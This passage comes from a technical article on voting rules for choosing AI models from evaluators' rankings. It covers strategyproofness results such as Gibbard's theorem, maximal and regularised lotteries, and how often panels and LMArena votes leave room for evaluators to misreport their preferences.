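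Maximal lotteries are not PC-strategyproof. Brandt and colleagues proved that no other Condorcet-consistent rule is PC-strategyproof either if there are at least four models and an odd number of evaluators that is at least five.

An example with three models and three evaluators illustrates the main step. The evaluators rank the models A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The first evaluator can make B the Condorcet winner by swapping her top two. If she is to gain nothing by this, the rule must respond to her honest ranking with a lottery that she likes at least as much as B for certain. Under PC, this means that A must be at least as likely as C. The second evaluator can make C the winner in the same way, so B must be at least as likely as A. The third can make A the winner, so C must be at least as likely as B. All three probabilities must therefore be equal.

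With three models, the Condorcet rule satisfies all such requirements if it resolves cycles by picking one of the three at random with equal probability. Richard Potthoff proposed this rule in 1970, and Brandt and colleagues adapt it to panels with majority ties.

With four models, no rule can meet all the requirements. The proof uses two panels of five evaluators that differ in only one person's ballot. Neither panel has a Condorcet winner, but several different changes to a single ballot would create one. Comparing each panel with these altered versions shows that a rule meeting the requirements would have to give A, B and C a one-in-three chance each on the first panel, and A, B and D a one-in-three chance each on the second. The evaluator whose ballot differs prefers D to C, so on the first panel she gains by submitting her ballot from the second. Adding pairs of evaluators with opposite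 rankings, which cancel out, extends the proof to larger odd panels.

Instead of Condorcet consistency, a second theorem requires the rule to treat all evaluators alike and all models alike, and to be PC-efficient, meaning that no other lottery is better by PC for one evaluator and at least as good for the rest. No such rule is PC-strategyproof when there are at least four models and three evaluators, though the theorem does not cover panels of exactly four or six evaluators.

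This result applies even to random dictatorship, which is PC-strategyproof but not PC-efficient. In the earlier panel, three of five evaluators rank A first, and the other two, whose favourites are B and C, rank it second. Deploying A for certain is better for the first three than drawing an evaluator with equal probability and deploying her favourite. By PC, it is no worse for the other two, because each loses an equal chance of her best and worst outcomes.

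### Limiting which utilities count

Another way to weaken Gibbard's standard is to keep expected utility but require only that evaluators whose utilities fall within a chosen set U cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. Lederer calls this U-strategyproofness. It allows rules that are more decisive than random dictatorship, provided that evaluators strongly prefer their favourites.

One such rule, which appeared earlier for a panel of nine with k = 1, deploys a model outright if all but at most k evaluators rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot at random. Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the values an evaluator places on her first choice, her second choice and so on, with uₘ for her last. Lederer proved that the rule is strategyproof for exactly those evaluators with

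u₁ − u₂ ≥ k(u₂ − uₘ).

If k = 2, for example, the gap between her first and second choices must be at least twice the gap between her second and last choices.

Another of Lederer's rules deploys the model that a majority ranks first, if there is one, and otherwise draws with equal odds from the models that at least one person ranks first. The required gap between an evaluator's first and second choices doesn't depend on panel size but grows with the number of models. If she values her second to fifth choices at 3, 2, 1 and 0, she must value her first at 9 or more.

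Lederer proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof, even if all evaluators have the same known utility for each rank, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0 from first choice to last. The proof covers four or more models and five or more evaluators, except for groups of six or eight evaluators.

The proof considers two kinds of evaluator. The first kind values her second choice at more than halfway from her last to her first. Three such evaluators form a Condorcet cycle over A, B and C, and each ranks any other models between her second choice and her last. Each can make her second choice win for certain by swapping her top two. If all three report honestly, any lottery over A, B and C gives them an average utility of (u₁ + u₂ + uₘ)/3, where u₁, u₂ and uₘ are the utilities of a first, second and last choice, because each model comes first for one evaluator, second for another and last for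 the third. This average is less than u₂, and giving some probability to the other models doesn't help, since everyone values those at less than u₂. So at least one evaluator gains by lying.

For evaluators who value their next-to-last choice at less than halfway between their last and first choices, the proof uses three panels, each with a Condorcet winner. In each panel, one evaluator ranks that winner next to last and can create the same cycle by lying. Averaging again shows that at least one of these three evaluators would gain. With four or more models, the second choice is worth more than the next-to-last, so every pattern of utilities belongs to at least one of these groups.

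With three models, both arguments apply except when an evaluator values her second choice exactly halfway between her favourite and her last choice. She then prefers a lottery to her second choice exactly when it makes her favourite more likely than her last choice, which is also the condition for preferring it under PC. The Condorcet rule with an equal draw is strategyproof for her. A real panel seems unlikely to have exactly these utilities.

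Lederer traces most of the difficulty to evaluators who are nearly indifferent between their top two models. If the top two are close enough in value, no ex post efficient rule that is strategyproof for that pattern of utilities can do much better than a random dictatorship at favouring popular models. Suppose nine evaluators each value their first three choices at 100, 99 and 0. Lederer's bound implies that such a rule can't guarantee an 80% chance to a model that seven of them rank first. Choosing an evaluator at random and taking their top model already gives it 78%. Near-indifference is probably common when a panel compares successive versions of similar models, so Gibbard's conclusion doesn't depend only on far-fetched utilities.

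### Single deployments and shares of traffic

If the hospital draws once and uses the chosen model for a year, an evaluator may reasonably prefer the lottery that is more likely to give her the better model, as PC assumes. This assumption is most plausible when she can rank the models but has no clear sense of how much better one is than another. PC is a poor guide to her preferences if one possible outcome is much worse than the rest. For example, if C sometimes invents drug doses, few evaluators would give up a certain B for a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of C, even though the gamble is better under PC.

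Hoang notes that risk-averse voters have even less reason to unseat a Condorcet winner than PC implies. But an evaluator who works for a model's developer may prefer the risk, because she cares whether her employer's model wins and very little about which model wins if it doesn't. In the panel of five where W won with honest ballots, the lie gave X and Y a one-in-five chance each. The evaluator gained nothing under PC, but if X's developer employed her, her employer's chance of the contract rose from zero to 20%. Expected utility is therefore the better test for a single deployment when some evaluators may have a commercial stake, and the PC results are reassuring mainly for panels without such evaluators.

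If the hospital splits its letters among the models instead, luck matters much less, because it averages out over thousands of letters. The expected-utility formula, with shares in place of probabilities, then gives an evaluator's utility. PC would compare the number of letters that improve with the number that get worse, regardless of how large the changes are.

The sure-thing result offers almost no protection in this case. A developer who is paid by the letter wants a larger share for its model, and the sure-thing definition doesn't count a larger share as a gain if the same models stay in use. Stochastic dominance does count it as a gain when the extra share comes from the evaluator's last choice. This happened when an evaluator in the evenly divided panel of nine voted against her favourite.

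## Selection rules that remove or limit the incentive to misreport, and their costs

A hospital that worries about false ballots can change its selection rule. Evaluators never gain by lying if one of them is drawn at random to decide, or if the panel holds a majority vote on a randomly drawn pair of models. Both procedures ignore much of what the panel reports. Other rules use more of that information and limit what a liar can achieve, but evaluators can sometimes gain by lying under them.

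### What random dictatorship gives up

A random dictatorship deploys a Condorcet winner only when the evaluator drawn ranks it first, which may never happen. Suppose nine evaluators compare four models. Three rank A first, three rank C first, three rank D first, and all nine rank B second. B beats each of the others by six votes to three, but the draw can't select it. All nine may prefer B to the draw, as with the compromise model in Gibbard's second corollary.

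The loss can grow with the number of evaluators. Suppose each of n evaluators has a different favourite, values a common second choice almost as highly, and gets no utility from the other evaluators' favourites. Deploying the second choice then produces nearly n times as much total utility as drawing one evaluator at random and deploying her favourite. With utilities between 0 and 1, the ratio can't exceed n, because every evaluator has at least a 1/n chance of getting her favourite.

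Random dictatorship also gives an evaluator with a stake in the result a chance to decide it alone. Suppose eight of nine evaluators rank D last because it sometimes invents drug doses, and the ninth, who works for D's developer, ranks it first. Random dictatorship then has a one-in-nine chance of choosing D. It is strategyproof, but in this case it is riskier than a maximal lottery, which gives D no chance. Eight evaluators prefer every other model to D, so the ninth cannot change that by misreporting.

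### What the random pair gives up

With m models there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and a Condorcet winner belongs to m − 1 of them. It wins whenever the hospital draws one of those pairs, so it wins with probability 2/m, which is 67% with three models and 20% with ten. Even if all nine evaluators rank ten models in the same order, the hospital has an 80% chance of deploying a model other than the one they all rank first.

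This procedure is the same as the randomised Copeland rule, which gives each model a probability proportional to the number of rivals it beats. Some training pipelines use a related method. Halpern and colleagues report that developers often replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before fitting Bradley–Terry scores, which then rank the answers by how many rivals they beat. But always picking the top-ranked answer isn't strategyproof, because it leaves out the random draw that removes the incentive to lie.

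### Limits on every strategyproof rule

Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023) proved in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that, with at least three models and three evaluators, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner more than a 2/m chance of selection, where m is the number of models. Among strategyproof rules that treat all evaluators alike and all models alike, only the randomised Copeland rule reaches this limit.

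Salvador Barberà proved in 1979 that every strategyproof rule with this equal treatment is a mixture of a rank-based rule and a pair-based rule. With m models, a pair-based rule divides 2/(m(m − 1)) of probability between the two models in each pair, depending on how many evaluators prefer each. A model belongs to m − 1 pairs, so it can get at most 2/m in total. A rank-based rule gives a model some probability for its place on each ballot, with higher places earning at least as much as lower ones. It can't guarantee a Condorcet winner more than 2/m either, because that model may be ranked near the middle of every ballot.

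Under Gibbard's theorem, tolerating a small chance of a bad choice still leaves a strategyproof rule close to random dictatorship. Call a model dominated if every evaluator ranks it below the same other model. Brandt and colleagues proved that if a strategyproof rule for choosing among m models never selects a dominated model with probability above β, then random dictatorship makes up at least 1 − mβ of the rule. If a hospital choosing among ten models accepts at most a 1% chance of selecting any given dominated model, a strategyproof rule must therefore be at least 90% random dictatorship.

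They also found the exchange rate between the two goals. With at least four models and five evaluators, a strategyproof rule that guarantees a Condorcet winner a probability of α must sometimes give a dominated model at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) times α. For ten models, the options look like this:

| Rule | Guarantee for a Condorcet winner | Most a dominated model can get |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0% | 0% |
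| Coin toss between the two procedures | 10% | 8.9% |
| Random pair | 20% | 17.8% |

Mixtures of these two procedures are the best available, at least among rules that treat evaluators alike and models alike. But the limits assume that the rule must handle every combination of rankings. If a panel is sure to have a Condorcet winner, the hospital can simply deploy that model, as an earlier section explained.

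Evaluators can also have an incentive to misreport when their rankings are combined into a leaderboard. Gibbard's theorems don't settle the case in which an evaluator wants the published ranking to resemble her own. Eberl and Lederer (2026) study this case using the Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. They proved that with four or more options, no ranking rule that treats voters alike can both respect unanimous opinion and prevent voters from gaining by lying. They found the proof with a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical constraints, and verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle.

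### Capping a group's influence

If no attractive rule removes the incentive to lie, a hospital can ask for a limit on the damage. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a condition called population-bounded manipulability. Take all the evaluators whose favourite is a certain model, and let w be their share of the panel. However they change their ballots, the probability of their favourite must stay at or below

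γ₁w + γ₂,

where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to one. Only a group that makes up the whole panel can then make its favourite certain.

Random dictatorship meets the strictest version, with γ₁ = 1, because a model's probability equals its share of first places. Maximal lotteries and the Borda count don't meet any version. This failure is weaker evidence of vulnerability to lying than the condition's name suggests, because a rule can fail even when every evaluator is honest. In the panel where five evaluators rank A first and four rank B first, the maximal lottery picks A with certainty under honest reports. Five ninths of the panel therefore have complete control, which every version of the condition forbids. Any rule that always deploys a majority's favourite fails for the same reason.

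Kim and colleagues want a rule that meets the condition and needs only pairwise comparisons. Random dictatorship doesn't qualify, because pairwise comparisons don't show how many evaluators rank each model first. For example, if one evaluator ranks the models A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B, even though one evaluator now ranks B first and neither did before.

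Comparisons do put an upper limit on a model's share of first places. Everyone whose favourite is model A votes for A against every rival, so A's share of first places can't exceed its lowest vote share in any comparison. The proposed rule deploys each model with probability proportional to this lowest share, u.

At the hospital, A does worst against C, with 4/9 of the votes; B does worst against A, with 2/9; and C does worst against B, with 3/9. These shares add up to one, so the lottery chooses A, B and C with probabilities 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9, the same as picking an evaluator at random with equal chances. The two methods don't always match exactly. With ten models, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its proportional share on every panel.

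The rule never picks a dominated model, since such a model's worst share is zero. It is also monotonic, unlike the maximal lottery. But it is not a random dictatorship, so by Gibbard's theorem someone can sometimes gain by lying. One of the hospital's two B supporters can do so by reporting C, B, A instead of B, C, A. C's worst share rises to 4/9, and the lottery becomes 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C. Her lie cuts the chance of her last choice, A, from 44% to 40%, but it also cuts the chance of her favourite, B, from 22% to 20%. She gains only if her utility for C is more than a third of the way from her utility for A to her utility for B, whereas under the maximal lottery the same lie helped her whatever her utilities were.

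Kim and colleagues proved that a group of evaluators who share a favourite can't raise its probability above u/(u + 1 − w), where w is the group's share of the panel and u is the favourite's share of the votes in its worst comparison. This limit is never more than (w + 1)/2. For a tenth of the panel, that simpler limit is a weak 55%, but the exact one is often much tighter. It is 25% if the group's favourite gets 30% of the votes in its worst comparison. At the hospital, u equals w for all three models, so no group can raise its favourite's chance.

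A rule that gives every group some proportional share can't also be Condorcet-consistent, since it would then have to give a Condorcet winner all the probability, leaving none for other groups' favourites. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter, β, that shifts probability towards models with a high worst share. When β is zero, the rule is unchanged. As β grows, the probability of choosing the model with the highest worst share, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one, approaches 1.

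The paper tested the rules on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. By lying, a group raised its favourite's probability of being chosen by an average of 0.061 under the Borda-style rule, 0.012 under the maximal lottery and 0.0009 under the paper's own rule with β = 1. Proportionality made the chosen film much less popular, though. With β = 0, the film picked by the paper's rule beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, against 77% for the maximal lottery.

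A hospital that divides its letters among several models can limit the gain from lying in another way. Suppose each evaluator lists the models she approves of, and her utility is the share of letters that go to them. The Nash product rule chooses the division that maximises the product of everyone's utilities. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen proved that under this rule an evaluator can at most double her utility by lying. If each of the hospital's nine evaluators approves only her favourite, the rule again splits the letters 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9.

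### Pulling the lottery towards a reference

Maximal lotteries are easy to manipulate partly because they can change abruptly when a margin changes sign. A regularised lottery changes more smoothly. The hospital chooses a reference lottery, such as equal chances for all models or its current mix, and each player in the game that defines the maximal lottery is penalised for departing from that reference. The usual penalty is a weight, τ, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

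The equilibrium gives each model x a probability proportional to

ρ(x) × exp(mₓ/(2τ)),

where ρ(x) is its reference probability and mₓ is its average margin, as a fraction of the panel, against a model drawn from the equilibrium lottery itself. With a heavy penalty, the result stays close to the reference. As τ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximal lottery.

In the evenly divided panel of nine, an evaluator who prefers A, then B, then C could help A by reporting B, A, C. With τ = 0.125 and equal reference chances, the same lie has a different effect:

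| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either lottery, honest ballot | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Maximal lottery, false ballot | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Regularised lottery, false ballot | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Voting against A no longer helps A. The evaluator still gains by misreporting if B's value to her is above roughly the midpoint between C's and A's, but she can gain at most about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 under the maximal lottery.

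The weight used here, 0.125, is the smallest that guarantees monotonicity for full rankings. Holliday and colleagues proved that the minimum rises to 0.375 if evaluators may skip comparisons, as visitors to a leaderboard do. A smaller weight may be enough for real panels. In rankings from OpenAI's CoVal dataset, the violations that Holliday and colleagues looked for had disappeared by τ = 0.1.

A related flaw remains under any penalty. Holliday and colleagues proved that however large τ is, adding an evaluator who ranks a model first can lower that model's probability. In such cases, an evaluator who cared only about her favourite would do better not to take part.

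*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* also proves that regularisation improves the formal properties of maximal lotteries, which it calls the von Neumann winner rule, but that the Borda count still fails key conditions when regularised.

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, use a stability result from which a limit on the gain from lying follows. Under this result, the equilibrium moves by no more than the change in the margins divided by the strength of the penalty. One false ballot among n changes each margin by at most 2/n of the panel. For the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the changes in the models' probabilities, ignoring their signs, then add up to at most 1/(τn). At most half of that can be probability moving from worse models to better ones. If an evaluator's utilities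 run from 0 to 1, she therefore can't gain more than

1/(2τn).

| Evaluators | Limit with τ = 0.125 | Limit with τ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.44 | none |
| 999 | 0.004 | 0.063 |
| 9,000 | 0.0004 | 0.007 |

The limit is too loose to be much use for the hospital's panel of nine, and with the lighter penalty it exceeds 1 and so rules out nothing. It is far more useful for large panels with narrow majorities. In the earlier panel of 9,001, one false ballot took 40% of the probability away from the Condorcet winner, W. With τ = 0.125, no single ballot in that panel can be worth more than 0.0004 to the person who casts it.

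The regularised lottery also reduces the influence of honest ballots. On that panel W leads its rivals by a single vote, and the lottery gives each model almost exactly its reference probability of one third. Perhaps that is fair for a near-tie. It is harder to defend on the panel of five against four, where A beats both rivals and everyone prefers B to C. With τ = 0.125 and equal reference chances, A gets 52%, B gets 42% and C gets 6%. A Condorcet winner always gets more than its reference probability but is never certain to be chosen, and dominated models always keep some chance.

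The reference also gives power to whoever sets it. If the hospital uses its current mix of models, the supplier of the existing model starts with an advantage. Ma and colleagues suggest adding each model's cost to the penalty, which a hospital might well want, but this adds another number that people can dispute.

### Feedback that trains a model

Annotators' reports can also shape a model during training, and an annotator may exaggerate in her reports to pull the model toward what she prefers. Kim and colleagues contrast their rule with work that redesigns the training procedure to make it strictly strategyproof.

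Suppose nine annotators each say how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Five say 2 and four say 9. If the developer trains the model towards the average, 5.1, any of the four can push it up by reporting 10. If the developer uses the median, 2, reporting 10 changes nothing. An annotator can move the median only by reporting a number on the other side of it from her ideal, which moves it further from what she wants.

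Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out a median that removes the incentive to misreport here, because the example assumes that everyone wants the model as close as possible to her own number on a single scale. With several scales, say caution and length, the developer can take a separate median for each, but annotators then have no incentive to misreport only if their ideal level of caution doesn't depend on how long the answers are. The median also leaves the four cautious annotators seven points from what they want, while the average would have left everyone within four.

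### Comparing the rules

The table covers the case where every evaluator submits a full ranking of m models. In the last row, w is the share of evaluators with the same favourite.

| Rule | What lying can achieve | Condorcet winner's chance | Can a dominated model win? | When chance decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a Bradley–Terry ranking | Sometimes a gain, with no general cap | Can be zero | No | Only to break ties |
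| Random dictatorship | Nothing | Its share of first places | No | Unless all share a favourite |
| Random pair | Nothing | 2/m | Yes | Always |
| Maximal lottery | Sometimes a gain, even on large panels | Certain | No | Cycles and ties |
| Regularised lottery | A gain of at most 1/(2τn) | More than its reference chance | Yes | Always |
| Kim and colleagues' rule with β = 0 | Sometimes a gain, with a group's favourite capped at (w + 1)/2 | At least its share of first places divided by the sum of worst shares | No | Unless all share a favourite |

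### Whether strategyproofness is worth the price

The drawbacks of a strategyproof rule apply to every panel, including those where nobody would have lied. Suppose ten models include a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet-consistent rule deploys that model on every panel where lying doesn't spoil the result. The best guarantee a strategyproof rule can offer is a 20% chance of deploying it. Lying would have to spoil more than 80% of panels before the hospital did better by relying on that guarantee. With three models, the threshold falls to a third. Random dictatorship can beat the guarantee when the Condorcet winner is also the first choice of many evaluators, but the hospital can't count on that.

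A manipulable rule's good properties, however, hold only for the ballots it receives. Brandt and colleagues point out that theorists prove these properties by assuming that everyone votes honestly. If the ballots are false, a Condorcet-consistent rule selects the majority winner of the false ballots. The hospital may also want to keep the comparisons as a record of which model writes better letters, or pass them to a developer for training, and false comparisons would spoil both uses. For these uses, the random pair is better than random dictatorship, which gives an evaluator no reason to rank carefully below her first choice.

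For a single deployment, random dictatorship seems to sacrifice too much, because the hospital would give up most of its chance of deploying a model that beats all the others. The hospital can do a good deal to reduce lying without changing the rule, by keeping running totals private, leaving out evaluators with a stake in the result and collecting more reports when the lead is narrow. If it instead divides the letters among models, random dictatorship gives each model a share equal to its share of first choices, which many people would accept as fair even if nobody were tempted to lie.

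Public leaderboards can't be strategyproof, because strategyproofness assumes that each person casts one ballot. Under a random dictatorship, a visitor who voted a hundred times would have a hundred chances of being the dictator. Operators have to limit repeat voting with bot checks and reweighted scores, whichever rule they use.

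## How often real comparison data leave room for manipulation

Under a maximal lottery, whether an evaluator can gain by misreporting depends on what everyone reports. If the honest rankings of three models form a majority cycle, someone on an odd-sized panel can always gain. If the rankings instead produce a Condorcet winner, an evaluator acting alone can gain only when that winner leads another model by a single vote. One can count how many possible panels meet these conditions, and look for cycles and narrow margins in votes on real AI systems.

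### Counting every possible panel

If everyone is honest, the 10,077,696 possible sets of rankings from nine evaluators of three models divide as follows under the maximal lottery:

| Honest rankings | Number of sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority cycle | 785,820 | 7.8% |
| Condorcet winner that one evaluator could gain by unseating | 2,577,960 | 25.6% |
| Condorcet winner that no single evaluator could gain by unseating | 6,713,916 | 66.6% |

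The hospital's panel belongs in the top row, where at least one evaluator can gain by lying whatever her utilities are. In the middle row, an evaluator can gain by lying only if she prefers her favourite to the winner strongly enough. Panels in both rows are manipulable under Gibbard's definition, and together they make up a third of all possible panels. If a lie must help whatever the evaluator's utilities are, the share is only 7.8%.

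The difference matters for reading the simulations by Brandl and colleagues, who conclude that maximal lotteries are "rarely manipulable". They use the narrower standard.

With 9,001 evaluators ranking at random, the middle row's share falls to about 0.8% of the total, because two models rarely finish exactly one vote apart on a panel that large. The share of cycles rises slightly, to about 8.8%. A lone evaluator gains little by lying in these cycles, but more than in the earlier panel of 9,000, where every margin was 3,000. Margins between randomly ranked models are usually around the square root of the number of evaluators, about 95 here, so one lie can typically move a few tenths of a percentage point of probability, compared with less than a hundredth of a percentage point in the earlier panel.

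### Quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that at least one opportunity for manipulation exists. Since 2008, mathematicians have proved stronger versions that guarantee a minimum frequency of such opportunities when every voter's ranking is random.

Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved the first of these for rules that choose among three options without using chance and treat the options alike. In their setup, all n voters have random rankings, and one voter's ranking is replaced with another random one. The probability that the replacement helps that voter, summed over all voters, is at least Cε², where C is a positive constant and ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. Specifically, ε is the smallest share of ranking sets on which the outcome would have to change to make the rule dictatorial.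 At least one voter therefore gains from a random lie with probability at least Cε²/n.

Computer scientists had hoped that manipulation might be rare in practice because finding a successful lie can be computationally hard. The theorem weakens that hope because a voter who knows the other ballots can try random rankings until one works.

Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz later extended the result to three or more options and to rules that favour some options over others. They proved that if a rule is far from every non-manipulable rule, the share of ranking sets that can be manipulated is at least one divided by a polynomial in the numbers of voters and options. This covers a hospital's rule of deploying the top model in a Bradley–Terry ranking and breaking ties in a fixed order. It doesn't cover maximal lotteries, because they use chance.

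These guarantees are very loose. Mossel and Rácz's explicit bound shrinks so fast as the number of voters grows that, for nine evaluators, it guarantees less than one manipulable set of rankings in the ten million, while the original theorem already guarantees at least one. The quantitative theorems do establish that a rule without chance cannot make opportunities for manipulation vanishingly rare among random rankings unless it is close to an unmanipulable rule.

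Random rankings also describe poorly how people compare AI systems. If every ranking is equally likely, no model is better than any other, so nearly all contests are close. Evaluators of real models react to the same strengths and faults. If 60% of them prefer A to B, A wins by about 1,800 on a panel of 9,000, compared with about 95 under random rankings, and no small group can reverse that result. Near-ties are more plausible between successive versions of one model, or between the best models of competing developers.

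### Cycles among many options

How often cycles appear in a simulation depends on how it generates the rankings. The model used for the count above is called impartial culture. As *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) defines it, each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. Researchers also use several alternatives:

- Impartial anonymous culture treats every possible tally of rankings as equally likely. For nine evaluators and three models, 112 of the 2,002 tallies contain a cycle, or 5.6%.
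- The Mallows model starts from a reference ranking and makes a voter's ranking less likely the more pairs it reverses. A mixture of such models has several reference rankings, which can stand for groups with different tastes.
- The urn model draws a ranking and puts it back with extra copies, so later voters tend to agree with earlier ones.
- Spatial models place voters and options at points in a space, and voters prefer the options closest to them.

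Cycles become more common as options are added. Brandl and colleagues report that, with seven options, a Condorcet winner exists at least 63% of the time under impartial culture, a model they call highly unrealistic. In their simulations with 15 voters and spatial preferences, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but 59% of the time with 50. Cycles are therefore less likely when a hospital compares three models than when a leaderboard ranks dozens.

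Evidence from real votes is more reassuring than results from the impartial culture model. William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies published between 1955 and 2009 and concluded that cycles probably aren't widespread. Disagreement alone doesn't produce cycles. Lanctot and colleagues used Atari games as voters, and no two games gave the same ranking of the agents, but there was still a Condorcet winner.

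Even when there is no Condorcet winner, the lottery usually involves few models. The average given earlier, fewer than four options out of up to 30, comes from simulations under several preference models in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions* (Brandt and Seedig, 2016). By contrast, *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) reports that if a coin toss settles each majority, half of the options have a chance of being chosen on average, which would be 15 out of 30. This coin-toss model omits the fact that an option with broad support tends to win most of its contests, so it produces large cycles far too often.

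When the lottery gives only a few models a chance of being chosen, a manipulator has fewer options. The sizes of the margins matter mainly for comparisons among those few models. A false report about two models near the bottom changes nothing unless it is part of a larger effort that gives one of them a chance.

### Pooled votes on LMArena

Khalaf and colleagues computed the maximal lottery for votes that LMArena collected between April and July 2025. They kept 23 of the 53 models and the four most common prompt languages, which left 37,109 votes, an average of about 147 for each of the 253 pairs of models. The lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To change that result, manipulators would have to turn Gemini's lead over at least one rival into a tie or a loss.

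Although there was a single winner, the language groups disagreed about many pairs. Khalaf and colleagues calculated the probability that two randomly drawn groups would have opposite majorities, with larger groups more likely to be drawn. The highest possible value is 50%, and the five most disputed pairs scored between 42% and 47%. For example, users writing in English preferred Anthropic's Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while those writing in Chinese, Polish and Russian preferred Flash. Of the 86 comparisons between these two models, 54 (63%) used English prompts, so the probability that two random draws have opposite majorities is 2 × 0.63 × 0.37, or 47%.

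These rates probably overstate how deeply the groups disagree. The five pairs are the most extreme of 253, and some of the majorities are based on very few votes. For example, only five people writing in Chinese compared Opus 4 with Flash.

Khalaf and colleagues tested what happens when the mix of users changes, with everyone voting honestly. Their results still bear on lying because the lottery depends only on the margins. Replacing an honest evaluator with one who holds a different ranking changes the margins just as if the first had falsely reported that ranking. If a 1% shift in the mix of users makes the lottery jump, as it can in their example with English and Spanish speakers, false ballots from the right 1% of users would do the same.

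However, lying can shift margins in fewer ways than a change in population can. An evaluator who lies can move a margin only against her own preference, so many of the shifts that new users might cause would hurt any evaluator who tried to cause them by lying.

The lottery also depends on which honest votes happen to be in the sample. When Khalaf and colleagues computed it from 80% of the LMArena votes, its win rate was about six percentage points lower on the remaining 20%. With 147 comparisons between two equally good models, chance alone typically produces a margin of about 12 votes. Six people would have to reverse their votes to shift the margin by that much, and an operator who saw only the totals would struggle to tell such manipulation from chance.

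Under the earlier bound, a Condorcet winner is safe from k liars if its smallest margin is greater than 2k. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in only one of the five most disputed pairs, against OpenAI's o4 Mini, with 164 comparisons. The majority favoured o4 Mini in the 115 comparisons from English prompts, while the majority in each other language favoured Gemini in the remaining 49. Khalaf and colleagues don't break these numbers down into wins and losses, but Gemini's lead could have been at most 48. It would have needed to win all 49 comparisons in the other languages and lose by a single vote in English.

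So reversing 25 votes on this pair, out of more than 37,000 votes in total, would have been enough to put o4 Mini ahead of Gemini. The number needed is probably much smaller, since Gemini is unlikely to have won all 49. The reversal wouldn't necessarily make o4 Mini the winner, because it would also have to beat the other 21 models, but Gemini would no longer be certain to win.

### Subgroups and single prompts

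Pooling can also hide cycles. Ma and colleagues compared pooled results with results for individual prompts, using ten language models' answers to 8,742 benchmark prompts. Their method, NashEval, estimates a separate lottery for each kind of prompt. If only one of two models answered correctly, it won, and if both failed, they tied. If both succeeded, AI judges with different priorities (rigour, depth or efficiency) compared the answers.

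When Ma and colleagues pooled the comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other model on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and GPT-5 did so on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming. On single prompts, the lottery often split the probability among several models. For two of the programming prompts they show, it gave GPT-5 zero probability.

The experiment's design explains some of this. Only three judges compared the answers to each test prompt, and Ma and colleagues deliberately gave them different priorities. With so few judges, one can often reverse a majority. The same applies to their driving simulation, in which three scoring formulas with different weights for speed, lane position and safety compared five agents. Cycles appeared in about a third of the road set-ups, even though each formula was consistent on its own. Some of those cycles may have involved only the weaker agents and so not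 affected the lottery.

Human votes show a similar pattern. Ma and colleagues took 17,480 LMArena comparisons among 15 models and sorted them by language and by whether the prompt involved code, mathematics or detailed instructions. For several groups they computed one lottery directly from the group's own votes and another with NashEval, which also learns from the votes in other groups. The results for three groups of English prompts were:

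| Prompts involve | Group's own votes | NashEval |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Gemini 2.5 Pro 100% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 100% |
| Code only | DeepSeek R1 71.4% | DeepSeek R1 100% |
| Detailed instructions only | GPT-4.1 58.3% | DeepSeek R1 43.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 42.8% |

Even with all languages combined, 90% of the probability would have to move to different models to turn the lottery for coding prompts into the one for non-coding prompts. But the lotteries for prompts with and without detailed instructions were identical, so dividing the votes doesn't always reveal a disagreement.

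In the bottom row of the table, the two methods give different leading models for the same prompts, which suggests that the votes in that group don't establish which model is best. Ma and colleagues included groups with as few as 100 comparisons if they covered at least 94 of the 105 pairs, and counted the missing pairs as ties. A group near that minimum has about one vote per pair, so a single vote often decides which model in a pair has the majority. Some of the differences between groups must be noise. Whether a difference is noise hardly matters to a would-be manipulator, because a lottery computed from noisy votes responds to a false vote in the same way as any other.

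Narrow panels are therefore probably easier to manipulate than large pooled ones, because each vote counts for more and mixed lotteries seem to be more common. The hospital's panel of nine has as few votes per pair as many of these groups. But its evaluators share a single task, and if they also share a standard for a good letter, cycles should be less common than among judges chosen for their different priorities.

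Using a pooled leaderboard instead would make the result harder to change, but the hospital might get the wrong model. Gemini 2.5 Pro won the pooled LMArena vote, yet it had no chance of being chosen in the lottery for coding prompts without mathematics. A leaderboard dominated by general questions could be just as misleading about letters to patients.

### Pairs with few comparisons

Large leaderboards have weak points too, because some pairs have far fewer comparisons than others. In Khalaf and colleagues' data, which cover four languages, English prompts provided about 103 votes per pair on average and Chinese prompts about 10. Khalaf and colleagues divide each pair's margin by its number of comparisons, so one vote counts for more on pairs with fewer comparisons.

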